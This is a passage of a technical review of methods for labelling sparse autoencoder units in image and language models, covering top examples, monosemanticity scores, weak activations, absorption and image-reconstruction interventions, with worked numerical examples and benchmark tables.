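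*Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) makes the most direct visual argument for sparse units. It shows the top images of ordinary CLIP neurons beside those of sparse units. The neurons' images are mixed, while each unit's images share blond hair, a land or water background, or written words. For hair and backgrounds, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues chose units that were more active, by a set margin, on images with the attribute than on images without it, so these examples are not typical of the whole dictionary. But they chose the neurons by the same rule, and the neurons' top images were still mixed.

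Joseph and colleagues then set the selected units to zero. In one test, CLIP had to classify the gender of people in portraits without being misled by hair colour. Accuracy for the group it classified worst rose from 77.8 to 81.1 percent at the best layers, compared with at most 78.9 percent when they switched off neurons instead. They also raised units' activations, and some units had diffuse effects on CLIP's output or almost none. One explanation they consider is that such a large change pushes the network outside its normal range. Collecting top images avoids this problem because it doesn't change the activations.

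Their measurements also weaken the argument from sparsity for patches, because a unit that is active on few patches can still be fairly common across images. A typical image patch activated 300 to 700 of the 49,152 units, or about 0.6 to 1.4 percent, compared with 20 to 50 units per token in dictionaries for the language model GPT-2. This version of CLIP divides an image into 49 patches, so a unit that is active on 1 percent of patches could be active in up to 49 percent of images. The true figure will usually be lower, because neighbouring patches often activate the same unit.

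### Evidence that strong activations are reliable

Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, tested how well activations indicate that a concept is present. They used images and texts in which people had marked concepts, and found a direction in activation space for each concept. Many patches inside the marked regions had unremarkable activations. In OpenSurfaces, a collection of labelled surfaces, at most about 40 percent of these patches scored above the 98th percentile of patches from images without the concept. However, most images with the concept had at least one patch above that threshold.

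This suggests a simple detector that reports a concept if the strongest patch in an image exceeds a threshold. Goldberg and colleagues compared it with other methods using F1, a score that combines precision and recall and equals 1 for a perfect detector. With directions from linear classifiers in a Llama model, the strongest patch gave an F1 of 0.83 on COCO, compared with 0.67 for averaging over patches and 0.69 for asking the model directly whether the concept was present. The detector usually worked best when only the top 5 to 10 percent of activations from marked regions exceeded the threshold. A lower threshold let in too many activations from images without the concept.

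They also explain how a transformer could concentrate the signal in this way. Transformers use attention to pass information between patches or words. In their simplified model, an attention head both looks for a concept and writes more of it, so the concept's activation $s_i$ at position $i$ changes from one layer to the next as follows:

$$s_i^{\text{new}} = s_i + \lambda \sum_j \alpha_{ij}s_j, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{\gamma s_i s_j}}{\sum_k e^{\gamma s_i s_k}}$$

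The weights $\alpha_{ij}$ determine how much position $i$ takes from each position $j$, and $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ set the strength of the effect. For example, if both constants are 1 and there are 100 patches, one with an activation of 2, one with an activation of 1 and the rest at zero, one step changes the activations to about 2.73, 1.16 and 0.03. The gap between the top two grows from 1 to 1.57, while the gap between the second patch and the rest grows only from 1 to 1.13. The strongest patch gains the most because it attends most to itself. After enough steps, attention concentrates on the most extreme patches, and the relative differences among strong activations shrink again.

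Goldberg and colleagues also tested SAE units and found that detection was about equally good whichever share of the top activations they used. They suggest that SAE training already removes much of the noise. A supporter of top examples could welcome this finding, since it would mean that a unit's weaker activations indicate the same concept as its strong ones. But it also means the main evidence that top activations are especially reliable comes from other kinds of concept direction, so that evidence is less helpful for sparse units.

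The experiment also differs from labelling because Goldberg and colleagues started with a known concept and asked which activations reveal it, while a labeller starts with strong activations and has to find the concept. The top 5 to 10 percent is also a much larger sample than a row of images. For a concept with 100,000 marked patches, it would be 5,000 to 10,000 patches.

Choi and Lim (2025), in *ConceptScope*, provide evidence from sparse units themselves. They trained a dictionary of 32,768 units on CLIP and tested it on six collections of images labelled for objects, textures, backgrounds, facial attributes, emotions or actions. For each attribute, they found the unit that predicted it best on training images, then tested that unit on new images. The average F1 was 0.72, compared with 0.58 for the better of two methods based on automatic captions. The units' scores ranged from 0.83 for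 objects to 0.55 for emotions. Since people had labelled the attributes, this is good evidence that activations track recognisable concepts. It doesn't test names derived from top images, because they chose each unit using the attribute labels.

Choi and Lim also report an average correlation of 0.71 between a unit's activation and the presence of its concept, with averages between 0.55 and 0.90 for the individual collections. CLIP estimated the concept's presence by comparing each image with the concept's name. The units also came from CLIP, so the two quantities may agree partly because they share its errors.

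The way they calculated the correlation probably also raised it. They kept only images on which the unit was active, sorted them by activation, divided them into 100 groups and correlated the group averages. Averaging removes most of the variation between individual images. For instance, if the correlation across single images were 0.2 and each group held 20 images with nearly equal activations, the correlation between group averages would be about 0.67. The reported figure therefore supports a general trend, but it does not show that a unit's activation on one image is a good guide to how much of the concept that image contains.

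### The monosemanticity score

The monosemanticity score (MS) measures the similarity of the images that activate a unit. Pach and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, partly because no fixed number of top images suits every unit. They compute the score over a large set of images and give more weight to those that activate the unit strongly.

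They first rescale the unit's activations so that the lowest in the dataset becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. A separate image encoder then turns each image into a vector, and the similarity $s_{nm}$ of images $n$ and $m$ is the cosine of the angle between their vectors. With $\tilde a_n$ for the rescaled activation on image $n$, the score is:

$$\text{MS} = \frac{\sum_{n<m} \tilde a_n \tilde a_m s_{nm}}{\sum_{n<m} \tilde a_n \tilde a_m}$$

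The paper prints a different denominator, based on the total number of image pairs. With that denominator, a unit that fires on 50 of 50,000 images could score no more than about 0.000001. The paper reports scores of up to 1.00 for sparse units, which are consistent only with a weighted average like the one above.

Suppose a unit fires on only three images in the dataset. Two show parrots, with rescaled activations of 1 and 0.8, and the third shows a ruler, with an activation of 0.2.

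| Pair | Weight | Similarity | Weight × similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parrot 1 and parrot 2 | 1 × 0.8 = 0.80 | 0.9 | 0.720 |
| Parrot 1 and ruler | 1 × 0.2 = 0.20 | 0.1 | 0.020 |
| Parrot 2 and ruler | 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 | 0.2 | 0.032 |
| Total | 1.16 | | 0.772 |

The score is 0.772 / 1.16 = 0.67, whereas the plain average of the three similarities is 0.40. If the ruler's activation rose to 0.8, the score would fall to 0.41.

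Weak activations can matter if there are many of them. If a unit fires at full strength on five images and at a tenth of that strength on 50 more, pairs among the top five account for only about 21 percent of the total weight, so a high score is stronger evidence than five matching images.

To compare the score with human judgement, Pach and colleagues showed people two grids, each containing the 16 images that most activated one unit or neuron, and asked which grid's images looked more alike and more focused on one thing. The 71 participants judged 1,000 pairs, with three answers per pair. The majority agreed with the score in 79 percent of cases. Agreement was only about 56 percent when the two grids' scores differed by less than 0.1, and 93.5 percent when they differed by 0.8 to 0.9 (an appendix gives 100 percent for that range). The score therefore captures visible similarity fairly well,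 but participants did not have to name a concept or predict what else would activate the unit.

Sparse units scored much higher than neurons on average. In the CLIP model that Pach and colleagues studied, neurons averaged 0.0135, while the main dictionaries averaged between 0.03 and 0.23, depending on the layer and the type of SAE. Even in a dictionary with no more units than the layer had neurons, about 90 percent of units scored higher than the neurons, so the gain does not come only from size. Stricter sparsity also raised scores. In one series of dictionaries, reducing the number of active units per image from 50 to one raised the average from 0.07 to 0.37, but reduced the variance captured by the reconstruction from 75 percent to 31 percent.

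Part of the gap, however, may come from how the score treats dense activations. A typical neuron has positive and negative values, so after rescaling, most images probably end up in the middle and receive considerable weight. Among 50,000 images, a coherent top 16 would then barely affect the result. The neurons' scores have a standard deviation of only about 0.0003, which suggests that all of them are close to the average similarity of two arbitrary images. The comparison is good evidence that sparse units are more selective, but it doesn't show much about whether a neuron's few top images match.

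Even sparse units average only 0.23, far below the best scores. A figure that shows only a dictionary's highest-scoring units can therefore mislead readers about the rest.

The score also depends on the encoder used to measure similarity. Pach and colleagues mainly used DINOv2, which learned from images without labels, and repeated the work with a smaller CLIP model. The neurons averaged 0.0135 under DINOv2 but about 0.48 under CLIP, because CLIP gives even unrelated images fairly similar vectors. One dictionary averaged 0.23 under DINOv2 and 0.62 under CLIP. Its gain over the neurons was about 22% of the distance from their average to 1 under DINOv2 and 27% under CLIP, so the two encoders agree better than the raw scores suggest.

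Disagreements about which images belong together remain after the scale is corrected. An encoder that groups images mainly by their objects would give Fry's Italy unit a low score, because a dog and a page of writing look nothing alike, even though the unit may respond to one concept. The same encoder could give a high score to a unit that responds to two unrelated details that both occur in photographs of dogs.

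Pach and colleagues also tested whether a unit's top images predict its effect on a model's output. They used a model that answers questions about images, set one unit at a time to a high activation, gave the model a blank white picture and asked for a single word. Across 1,000 units, the average similarity between that word and the unit's 16 top images was 0.259, compared with 0.212 without the change. Random pairs of ImageNet images and class names scored 0.185, and correct pairs scored 0.283. On average, then, a unit's top images are somewhat informative about its effect on the output as well as about when it fires, but the average doesn't show how many units this is true of.

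### What the view assumes

Top examples are enough to label a unit only if they represent its other activations. In the invented unit with ten strong and 40 weak activations, the weak ones might all come from something else. A label based on the top ten would then cover 94 percent of the unit's squared contribution but be wrong for 80 percent of the images that activate the unit. That may be acceptable for explaining the unit's largest contributions, but not for using the unit to find every image with the concept. Choi and Lim found that unrelated concepts activated some of their units. They discarded units that never fired strongly or fired too widely, and kept 3,103 of 32,768. Their success with five top images per label therefore applies to fewer than a tenth of the original dictionary.

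Viewers also have to pick out the right property from everything the images share. The top images for Fry's Italy unit included several ambulances, which Fry attributed to the contents of ImageNet. A viewer who missed the watermark and the Italian writing might well have named the unit after the ambulances. It is easier to see that a grid looks coherent than to work out why, and only a test such as predicting the unit's response to new images can show whether a viewer has picked the right property.

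Coherence must also be unlikely to arise by accident. ImageNet contains many photographs of the same kinds of object, so even an arbitrary direction might have similar top images. This is why a comparison with random directions matters. Units that fire very rarely can also look coherent by accident. In the widest dictionaries of Pach and colleagues, the best units scored 1.00, which requires images with practically identical encoder embeddings. A unit that fired on only two near-duplicate photographs would reach that score without representing any general concept.

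## The view that a label must fit the whole range of activation

Most units have far more weak activations than strong ones, and weak activations also affect the network's output. A label that fits the top examples may not fit inputs that activate the unit weakly. Some researchers therefore argue that a good label should predict a unit's activation on any input, including those that don't activate it at all. The best-known evidence for this view comes from ordinary neurons, so it may apply less to sparse units.

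### How much of a neuron's effect comes from its top images

Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured how much of a neuron's effect on the output comes from the images that activate it most. They studied ResNet-50, a convolutional image-recognition network, and treated each of its channels as a neuron. They switched off one channel at a time by setting its activations to zero, and recorded what changed on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. They defined the impact of channel $k$ on image $x$ as:

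$$I_k(x) = \frac{\Delta\text{Acc}_k(x) - \Delta L_k(x)}{2}$$

The first term, the change in accuracy, is positive if the network classifies the image correctly only with the channel on, negative if only with it off, and zero otherwise. The second term is the loss with the channel on minus the loss with it off. Oikarinen and Weng divide each term by the network's corresponding total over the whole dataset. Suppose a network classifies 40 images correctly and has a total loss of 20. If switching off a channel makes one correct answer wrong and raises the loss on that image from 0.5 to 1.5, the accuracy term is 1/40 = 0.025, the loss term is −1/20 = −0.05, and the impact is 0.0375.

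They then sorted the images by the channel's mean activation and calculated the share of the total impact that comes from the top fraction $\beta$, which they call Top Impact:

$$\text{TI}_k(\beta) = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{\beta N} |I_k(x_{(i)})|}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} |I_k(x_j)|}$$

Here $N$ is the number of images and $x_{(i)}$ is the image with the $i$-th highest activation. If every image mattered equally, the top tenth would account for 10 percent of the impact. The averages over all channels were as follows.

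| Images included | First layer | Last block | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 15 (0.03%) | 0.054% | 0.319% | 0.258% |
| Top 100 (0.2%) | 0.319% | 2.007% | 1.522% |
| Top 1,000 (2%) | 2.743% | 13.59% | 10.22% |
| Top tenth | 12.42% | 39.38% | 31.42% |
| Top half | 55.23% | 84.55% | 77.46% |

An image in the top 15 has about 8.6 times the effect of an average image, but all 15 together account for only 0.258 percent of the average neuron's effect. MILAN bases its labels on these 15 images, and CLIP-Dissect uses the top 100, which account for 1.522 percent.

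Setting activations to zero may have spread the impact more evenly across images. If a channel is moderately active on most images, setting it to zero disturbs the network on nearly all of them, even where the channel is at its usual level. Replacing the activation with its average, as Oikarinen and Weng do in a later experiment, might have given the top images a larger share of the impact.

### Describing a neuron with several concepts

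Weaker activations would matter less for labelling if they came from the same concept as the strong ones. To check this, Oikarinen and Weng divided a neuron's activation range into eight equal intervals and counted the ImageNet classes of the images in each. Neuron 140 in the last block responds to different kinds of bird at different activation levels, so "birds" would fit most of its range. Neuron 136 responds to snow and skiing at high activations but to dog-like animals at lower ones. The labelling methods that rely on top images identified the snow but not the dog-like animals.

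Oikarinen and Weng propose describing such a neuron with a weighted sum of concepts, which they call a linear explanation:

$$s(x) = w_1 P(c_1 \mid x) + w_2 P(c_2 \mid x) + \dots$$

Here $s(x)$ is the predicted activation on image $x$, $P(c_1 \mid x)$ is the probability that the image contains concept $c_1$, and $w_1$ is that concept's weight. Suppose a neuron's explanation is 3 × snow + 1 × dog. An image of a ski slope with a 0.9 probability of containing snow and no dog gets a prediction of 2.7, and an image of a dog on grass with a 0.9 probability of containing a dog gets 0.9. With the single label "snow", the predicted activation for the dog image would be the same as for an image with neither snow nor a dog.

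To find the weights, they used SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP, to estimate how likely each of about 8,400 concepts is to appear in each image. They then added concepts one at a time, up to ten, and stopped when another concept barely improved the prediction. Neurons in the last block needed 4.7 concepts on average.

On 10,000 new images, the average correlation between predicted and real activations was 0.377 for linear explanations, 0.187 for CLIP-Dissect, 0.124 for Network Dissection and 0.092 for MILAN. Linear explanations have an advantage in this comparison because they can combine several concepts with numerical weights, while the other methods give a single description. A second SigLIP model did the scoring. When CLIP was used instead, the lead over CLIP-Dissect was smaller, at 0.296 to 0.173.

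Even the better explanations, the linear ones, failed to capture most of what the neurons do. When Oikarinen and Weng replaced a neuron's real activations with the predicted ones, linear explanations scored 0.073 on a scale where 1 means the network's loss is unchanged and 0 means the predictions are no better than using the neuron's average activation. They suspect that many neurons have no simple explanation and suggest trying the method on SAEs.

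### Strong and weak activations of sparse units

The Top Impact percentages do not apply to sparse units, which contribute nothing on the many inputs where they are inactive. The top 15 images can make up 30 percent of the inputs that activate a rare unit, and they account for at least that share of its effect if stronger activations matter at least as much as weaker ones. But a sparse unit could still respond to different concepts at different activation strengths, as neuron 136 does.

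In 2024, Templeton and colleagues compared how well labels fit strong and weak activations of four units from Claude 3 Sonnet. Claude 3 Opus rated about 1,000 activations of each unit for how well the text matched the unit's label. Texts that strongly activated a unit matched its label very well, and the match got worse as activations weakened. The Golden Gate Bridge unit also responded weakly to other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions. A unit for transit infrastructure responded weakly to instructions about which holes to use when fitting mechanical parts. Templeton and colleagues had chosen these four units because they were easy to interpret, so a typical unit's label might fit less well.

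They suggest several reasons for the decline. An activation's strength might reflect the model's confidence that a concept is present, or how central an example is to the concept. The SAE might have separated the concepts imperfectly. The label might also be slightly wrong in a way that shows only at lower activations, in which case a better label could fit the whole range.

When a label doesn't fit a unit's weaker activations, the reason matters, because a broader label fixes some cases but not others. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) gives two examples from a news classifier. One unit's strongest activations are all on nuclear weapons, while its weaker ones are on troops, threats and military operations. The label from the top examples is too narrow, and "international conflict" would cover both. Another unit responds most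 strongly to the Space Shuttle. Its weaker activations include a space probe and Star Trek, but also the word "shuttled" in a sentence unrelated to space. No slightly broader topic covers all of these. Kerrigan and colleagues describe this pattern as common, but they show only these two units and do not count others like them.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, measured the difference without using labels. They looked at five short texts at a time, four of which activated a unit to a similar degree, and tried to pick the odd one out themselves. Guessing would be right 20 percent of the time. Across 56 units from a small language model, they found the odd text 65 percent of the time on average, and 78 percent when the other four came from the strongest activations.

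In another version of the task, all five texts activated the unit and only the strength differed. A language model, Llama 3.1 70B, found a text from the weakest tenth of activations among four from the strongest tenth in 51 percent of trials. If each unit responded to a single concept that was simply present or absent, the figure should have been close to chance, or 20 percent. A unit that tracked the degree of one concept could also produce a high figure, but the model should then have been able to find a strong text among weak ones too. It did so only about 13 percent of the time. Weak examples therefore often differ from strong ones, and they may also be too varied for a strong one to stand out among them.

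For image models, *DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) reports a score, based on Oikarinen and Weng's test, for how well a single concept predicts a unit's activation across the whole probing dataset. For DINOv2, the original neurons averaged 10.5. Five types of SAE averaged between 27 and 33, although two others scored only 8 and 11. A single label therefore usually fits a sparse unit better than a neuron over the full range. But a sparse unit is inactive on most images, so much of the improvement could come from predicting when it is inactive. The score does not show how well the label separates strong from weak activations.

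### Whether weak activations are noise

If a sparse unit's weak activations are mostly noise, its label doesn't have to cover them. Templeton and colleagues expect very weak activations to mean little. They observed that setting activations below a threshold to zero can make units more specific without greatly increasing reconstruction error, which fits the idea that many weak activations come from interference between concepts.

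*Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) describes a unit that fits this account fairly well. In the top 70% of its activation range, the unit fires inside documentation in Python code. Below that, it fires in many kinds of text unrelated to code. A label based on the strong activations would be accurate for most of the range, and the rest has no obvious pattern to label.

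Paulo and Belrose's results suggest that weak activations are not pure noise, which would give the texts nothing in common. Even at the weakest activations, people and models found the odd text more often than chance. For the most interpretable units, accuracy stayed above 75 percent in the lowest tenth.

Quirke and colleagues also tried to remove weak activations by training dictionaries in which a unit's activation can only be 0 or 1. Most of these were transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict a layer's output from its input. In a small language model, the average unit became easier to interpret, but some units now fired extremely often and had no recognisable meaning, including one that was active on more than half of all tokens. When they weighted units by how often they fired, the advantage of the binary dictionaries disappeared. They suspect that information once held in weak activations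 moved into these very active units. If so, weak activations contain something the dictionary needs. The evidence is indirect, though, because making activations binary also removes the differences between moderate and strong ones. In a single run on a larger model, the binary dictionary was easier to interpret even after weighting.

Templeton and colleagues also state that the largest activations have the most effect on the model's behaviour. That is plausible for a single unit, but activation does not reliably indicate influence across different units. *Beyond Input Activations* (2025) compares the units most active on an input with those that most influence the output, as estimated from gradients. On average, only about 18 percent of the most active units were also among the most influential. A researcher could test whether a unit's weak activations matter by setting only those to zero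 and measuring the change in the output.

### Whether a unit fires on similar inputs

Even if weak activations are noise, a label can fail on inputs that match it but do not activate the unit. A unit's top examples might all be about watermelons, but they cannot show whether it fires on other texts about watermelons. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) defines a unit's sensitivity as the probability that it fires on inputs similar to its activating examples.

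They collected the ten texts that activate a unit most strongly and five more sampled with a preference for higher activations. They then asked GPT-4.1-mini to write ten similar texts and calculated the share that activated the unit. They did not give the model a label, because a poor label could lead it to write the wrong texts and make the unit look insensitive.

*SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a unit labelled "web development instructions" that did not activate at all on texts written from that label. The unit responded to a narrower subject, the programming language Dart, and texts written from a more precise description activated it strongly. The first texts failed because the label was too broad, not because the unit was insensitive.

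Tian and colleagues tested a dictionary of about one million units for the language model Gemma 2 2B. Most of the units they measured were fairly sensitive, but some with convincing labels had low sensitivity. Of 1,347 units whose labels scored at least 0.9 on an automatic test, 82 (about 6 percent) fired on no more than half of the new, similar texts, and 23 of those fired on no more than a fifth.

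To check that the new texts were similar to the unit's activating examples, annotators rated 62 that had failed to activate the unit, without knowing which texts were which. They judged 79 percent of these to be indistinguishable from the activating examples, compared with 83 percent of texts that did activate the unit. Poor writing by the model therefore explains few of the failures.

Tian and colleagues kept 2,061 of the 10,000 units they sampled. They excluded units that fired too rarely to provide 15 examples and units that often stopped firing when the surrounding text was shortened. The rarely firing units they excluded might be more or less sensitive than the rest.

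A common automatic test can miss low sensitivity. Quirke and colleagues examined a unit with a perfect score on this test, whose label was about the verb "search". The unit did not activate on several uses of the word, sometimes in the same passage as a use that activated it. The test had compared activating passages with random ones, and very few random passages contain "search", so the test rarely checked for these failures.

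### Absorption

One cause of low sensitivity is absorption, which Chanin and colleagues described in 2024. In absorption, a general unit does not fire on some inputs that fit its label because a more specific unit fires instead. Tian and colleagues give the example of a unit for mathematics that does not fire on a text about algebra because a separate unit for algebra does.

The sparsity penalty encourages a specific unit to absorb a more general direction. Suppose the direction (1, 0) represents mathematics in general and (0, 1) represents what is distinctive about algebra, so that a text about algebra has the activation vector (1, 1). A dictionary could reconstruct this vector with two units, each with an activation of 1, or with a single algebra unit that points along (0.71, 0.71) and has an activation of 1.41. If the penalty is 0.1 times the total activation, it is 0.2 for the two units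 and 0.14 for the single unit, so it favours the single unit. The algebra unit then absorbs the mathematics direction, and the mathematics unit fires only on other kinds of mathematics.

Top examples are unlikely to reveal the gap. The mathematics unit might show texts on geometry, probability and calculus, and few viewers would notice that algebra was missing. The label "mathematics" would be true of everything that activates the unit, but someone who used the unit to find mathematical texts would miss the ones about algebra. Similarly, a unit for water in an image dictionary might not activate on swimming pools if they had their own unit.

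Larger dictionaries have more room for specific units, and Tian and colleagues found that sensitivity falls as dictionaries grow. For Gemma 2 2B, average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 in dictionaries of about 65,000 units and 0.85 to 0.87 in dictionaries of about one million. Absorption may contribute to this decline, but the researchers did not measure how much.

A dictionary can also divide one concept between units that fire in different contexts. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, call this sharding. In one of their examples, one unit fires on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". The first fired 316 times in their sample and the second 57 times, but they fired together only seven times. Activating either one had a similar effect on the model's output. Each unit's top examples would suggest a narrow grammatical label and would not show this similarity.

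### Sampling across activation levels

Including weaker examples when writing a label is a simple way to make it fit more of the range. Quirke and colleagues gave a language model 40 passages taken from all ten tenths of a unit's activations.

Requiring a label to fit the whole range of activation can make it vague if the weaker examples have little in common with the strong ones. For the Python documentation unit, the model's label begins "Special characters and symbols used for various purposes". A reader would learn more from "documentation in Python code", even though that label fails on the weakest activations. Separate labels for strong and weak activations might work better than one label for both.

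Researchers can test any label at several activation levels, regardless of how it was written. Zhang and Wang ask a language model to use a unit's label to rank three texts that activate the unit to a low, medium and high degree. Random guessing would produce the right order one time in six. Across more than 600 SAEs for language models, the model got the order completely right about 62 percent of the time for the quarter of units that contribute most to the total activation, and 64 percent for the rest. The labels are therefore quite informative about how strongly a unit will respond.

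Ranking texts by activation can catch labelling errors that are missed by testing only whether a unit fires. Zhang and Wang constructed 80 artificial units and gave each a correct label and a false one that swapped the causes of high and medium activations. Ranking three texts favoured the correct label for all 80 units. Tests of only whether a unit fires favoured it for at most 22, because both labels give the same predictions about firing.

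### Clustering the top examples

Another remedy is to collect more top examples, divide them into groups, and label each group separately. Bağcı and colleagues do this for ordinary neurons in image models. Their method, DUNE, groups examples by which neurons in the previous layer caused the activation.

For each of a neuron's top examples, DUNE multiplies the activation of every earlier neuron by the weight connecting it to the neuron being studied. If the neuron being studied has three incoming weights of 2, 1 and 3, DUNE multiplies the activations of the three earlier neurons by 2, 1 and 3 respectively.

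| Patch | Earlier activations | Contributions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 4.5, 1, 0 | 9, 1, 0 | 10 |
| Ocean | 0, 1, 3 | 0, 1, 9 | 10 |

Both patches activate the neuron equally, but for different reasons. DUNE rescales the lists of contributions to the same length, groups similar ones with a clustering algorithm that sets the number of groups automatically, and replaces the neuron with one subunit per group. In this example, the dog subunit would have weights 2, 0.5 and 0, and the ocean subunit would have weights 0, 0.5 and 3. The dog patch gives them activations of 9.5 and 0.5, which sum to the original 10. Because the subunits always sum to the original neuron, the network's output does not change.

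In DINOv2, DUNE split one neuron into two subunits and another into four, and each subunit's top images were more consistent than the original neuron's. The subunits averaged 34.1 on the score that covers the whole activation range, compared with 10.5 for the original neurons and 33.0 for the best type of SAE.

Bağcı and colleagues use SAEs only for comparison, so these results do not show that clustering improves the labels of sparse units. The grouping step could in principle work for sparse units too, because an SAE's encoder also adds up weighted inputs. It would still start from the top examples, so it would miss a concept that appears only at weak activations unless the researcher collected enough examples to reach it.

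## The view that a label needs a controlled change

Sampling weaker activations and clustering strong ones both give the labeller more photographs, but these don't help the labeller distinguish two properties that always appear together. If every dark pattern in a dataset is also dense, a unit that responds to darkness and a unit that responds to density will have the same top examples and the same weak ones. Some researchers therefore argue that a label needs a controlled change, in which someone alters the unit or one property of the image, keeps everything else the same and observes the result.

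### Properties that occur together

The problem is worst with fine-grained categories such as bird species and car models, whose images differ in small details that often share the same patches. Gu and colleagues show units that fire on nearly the same images and regions but represent different things. In one pair, one unit represents whether a pattern is present and the other how dense it is. A heat map can't distinguish them because it highlights the same patches for both.

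The properties do not have to coincide exactly. Suppose a unit responds only to darkness, and darkness and density both follow a normal distribution across images, with a correlation of 0.9. In the 0.1 percent of images with the darkest patterns, darkness averages about 3.4 standard deviations above the mean, and density averages 0.9 times that, or about 3.0. A viewer would see patterns that are both extremely dark and extremely dense. Searching a larger dataset for still darker patterns would not help separate the two properties, because density would rise too.

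### Editing a unit and rebuilding the image

Gu and colleagues edit one unit and turn the result back into a picture. They scale the unit's activation by a factor $\gamma$ and add the resulting change to the original activation vector of each selected patch:

$$\mathbf{x}'_p = \mathbf{x}_p + (\gamma - 1)\, f_i(\mathbf{x}_p)\, \mathbf{d}_i$$

Here $\mathbf{x}_p$ is the vector for patch $p$, $f_i(\mathbf{x}_p)$ is the unit's activation there, and $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the unit's decoder direction. A factor of 0 removes the unit's contribution, 1 leaves the patch unchanged, and 2 doubles the contribution.

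In the invented dictionary from the start of the report, unit 3 had a direction of (0.6, 0.8) and an activation of 4.9 on the vector (3, 4). Multiplying that activation by 0 changes the vector to (0.06, 0.08), and multiplying it by 2 changes the vector to (5.94, 7.92). The formula starts from the original vector rather than the SAE's reconstruction, (2.94, 3.92), so the edit doesn't add the SAE's reconstruction error.

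The edit changes only the patches where the unit is most active, enough of them to cover 80 percent of its total activation in the image, and at least four. The edited patches then pass through the encoder's last layer and into an image decoder, a separate network that generates an image from patch vectors. The decoder comes from *Improved Baselines with Representation Autoencoders* (2026), which found that vision encoders retain enough low-level detail for this even though they aren't trained to reconstruct images.

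The viewer compares two versions of a picture, one with the unit turned down and one with it turned up. For one bird unit, the top examples suggested a label about pale tail feathers, but they also fitted labels about the tail's pose, its prominence or the bird being in flight. Turning the unit up made the tail whiter, which favours the label about colour. Turning up another unit added green herbs to three different photographs. This consistency matters because an accident of one reconstruction would probably not recur in the others.

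### Predicting which image activates a unit more

Gu and colleagues built a benchmark to measure whether these pictures help. They used two bird collections (NABirds and CUB), a car collection and ImageNet, each with two image encoders, DINOv3 and SigLIP 2, for a total of eight settings. In each setting they drew 1,000 units at random from those that passed their density and background filters, and chose five pairs of images per unit.

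The two images in each pair had to be similar under the encoder, above the 99th percentile for random pairs, but differ sharply in the unit's activation, with the lower value at most 15 percent of the higher. A language model, GPT-5.6-Terra, received some evidence about the unit and had to pick the image with the higher activation. It also wrote the text labels from the top examples. The table gives accuracy in percent, and guessing would score 50.

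| Images and encoder | Text label | Top examples | Top and interventions | Top and bottom | Top, bottom and interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NABirds, DINOv3 | 62.8 | 66.3 | 68.2 | 73.0 | 74.8 |
| NABirds, SigLIP 2 | 59.8 | 61.0 | 63.8 | 67.9 | 69.2 |
| CUB, DINOv3 | 59.0 | 64.3 | 65.4 | 70.3 | 71.4 |
| CUB, SigLIP 2 | 59.1 | 63.1 | 64.8 | 69.7 | 71.1 |
| Cars, DINOv3 | 61.5 | 67.4 | 68.4 | 73.2 | 74.3 |
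| Cars, SigLIP 2 | 61.4 | 65.5 | 66.0 | 69.4 | 71.0 |
| ImageNet, DINOv3 | 74.1 | 74.7 | 71.4 | 76.9 | 76.2 |
| ImageNet, SigLIP 2 | 71.1 | 71.8 | 72.3 | 73.5 | 73.9 |

Interventions improved accuracy in all 12 comparisons on birds and cars, so they seem to carry information that the photographs lack, but the gains are small. Averaged over the eight settings, interventions added 0.8 points to top examples alone and 1.0 point to top and bottom examples together. Bottom examples, which are photographs that activate the unit weakly or not at all, added 5.0 points to top examples. They also take almost no extra work to find, since the photographs are already ranked, whereas an intervention needs an image decoder that matches the encoder.

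On ImageNet with DINOv3, interventions lowered accuracy by 3.3 points without bottom examples and by 0.7 with them. With SigLIP 2, they raised it by 0.5 and 0.4 points respectively. Gu and colleagues point out that ImageNet's categories are coarser, which makes the right image easier to identify. That could explain a small gain, but not a loss of 3.3 points. The reconstructions may have misled the model in that setting. The ImageNet dictionary also had the largest reconstruction error of the four DINOv3 dictionaries, so its units may already have been poorer.

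### Why bottom examples help so much

Five photographs of birds with pale tails share many properties, including that they all show birds. Adding a photograph of a bird with a dark tail rules out the properties that the whole collection shares. This may be why bottom examples helped more on NABirds (6.7 and 6.9 points), where every image is a bird, than on ImageNet (2.2 and 1.7 points), where top examples already stand out from the rest. The test format probably contributed too, because the model had to tell a high-activation image from a low-activation one, which is the same contrast that a top and a bottom example show together.

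Bottom examples do not solve the original problem. If pale tails mostly occur on birds in flight, a typical bottom example will show a perched bird with a dark tail, and the viewer still can't tell whether the tail or the flight matters. A perched bird with a pale tail would settle the question, if the dataset has one. Gu and colleagues already search for similar images with contrasting activations when they build their test pairs, and a labeller could choose bottom examples by the same rule.

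The advantage of interventions also disappears when the output is a written label. In a smaller experiment on 200 NABirds units, one-sentence labels based on top and bottom examples gave 67.3 percent accuracy, and adding interventions gave 67.1 percent. When the model received the pictures themselves, adding interventions raised accuracy from 69.4 to 72.9 percent. Gu and colleagues suggest that one sentence can hold only a limited amount of information. Dataset attribution normally ends in a short label, so this is a serious limit on what interventions can add.

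Results vary considerably between these smaller samples. Top examples alone gave 70.6 percent in another test on 200 NABirds units and 63.4 percent in this one, so only comparisons within a sample are very informative.

Two common automatic measures of label quality did not detect these differences, and their scores stayed nearly the same whichever evidence went into the label. One uses CLIP to compare the label with the active image regions. The other uses a segmentation model to find the region that matches the label, then measures how well it overlaps with the region where the unit fires. Gu and colleagues conclude that such measures are too coarse for details like the colour of a tail.

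### What an imperfect decoder does to the evidence

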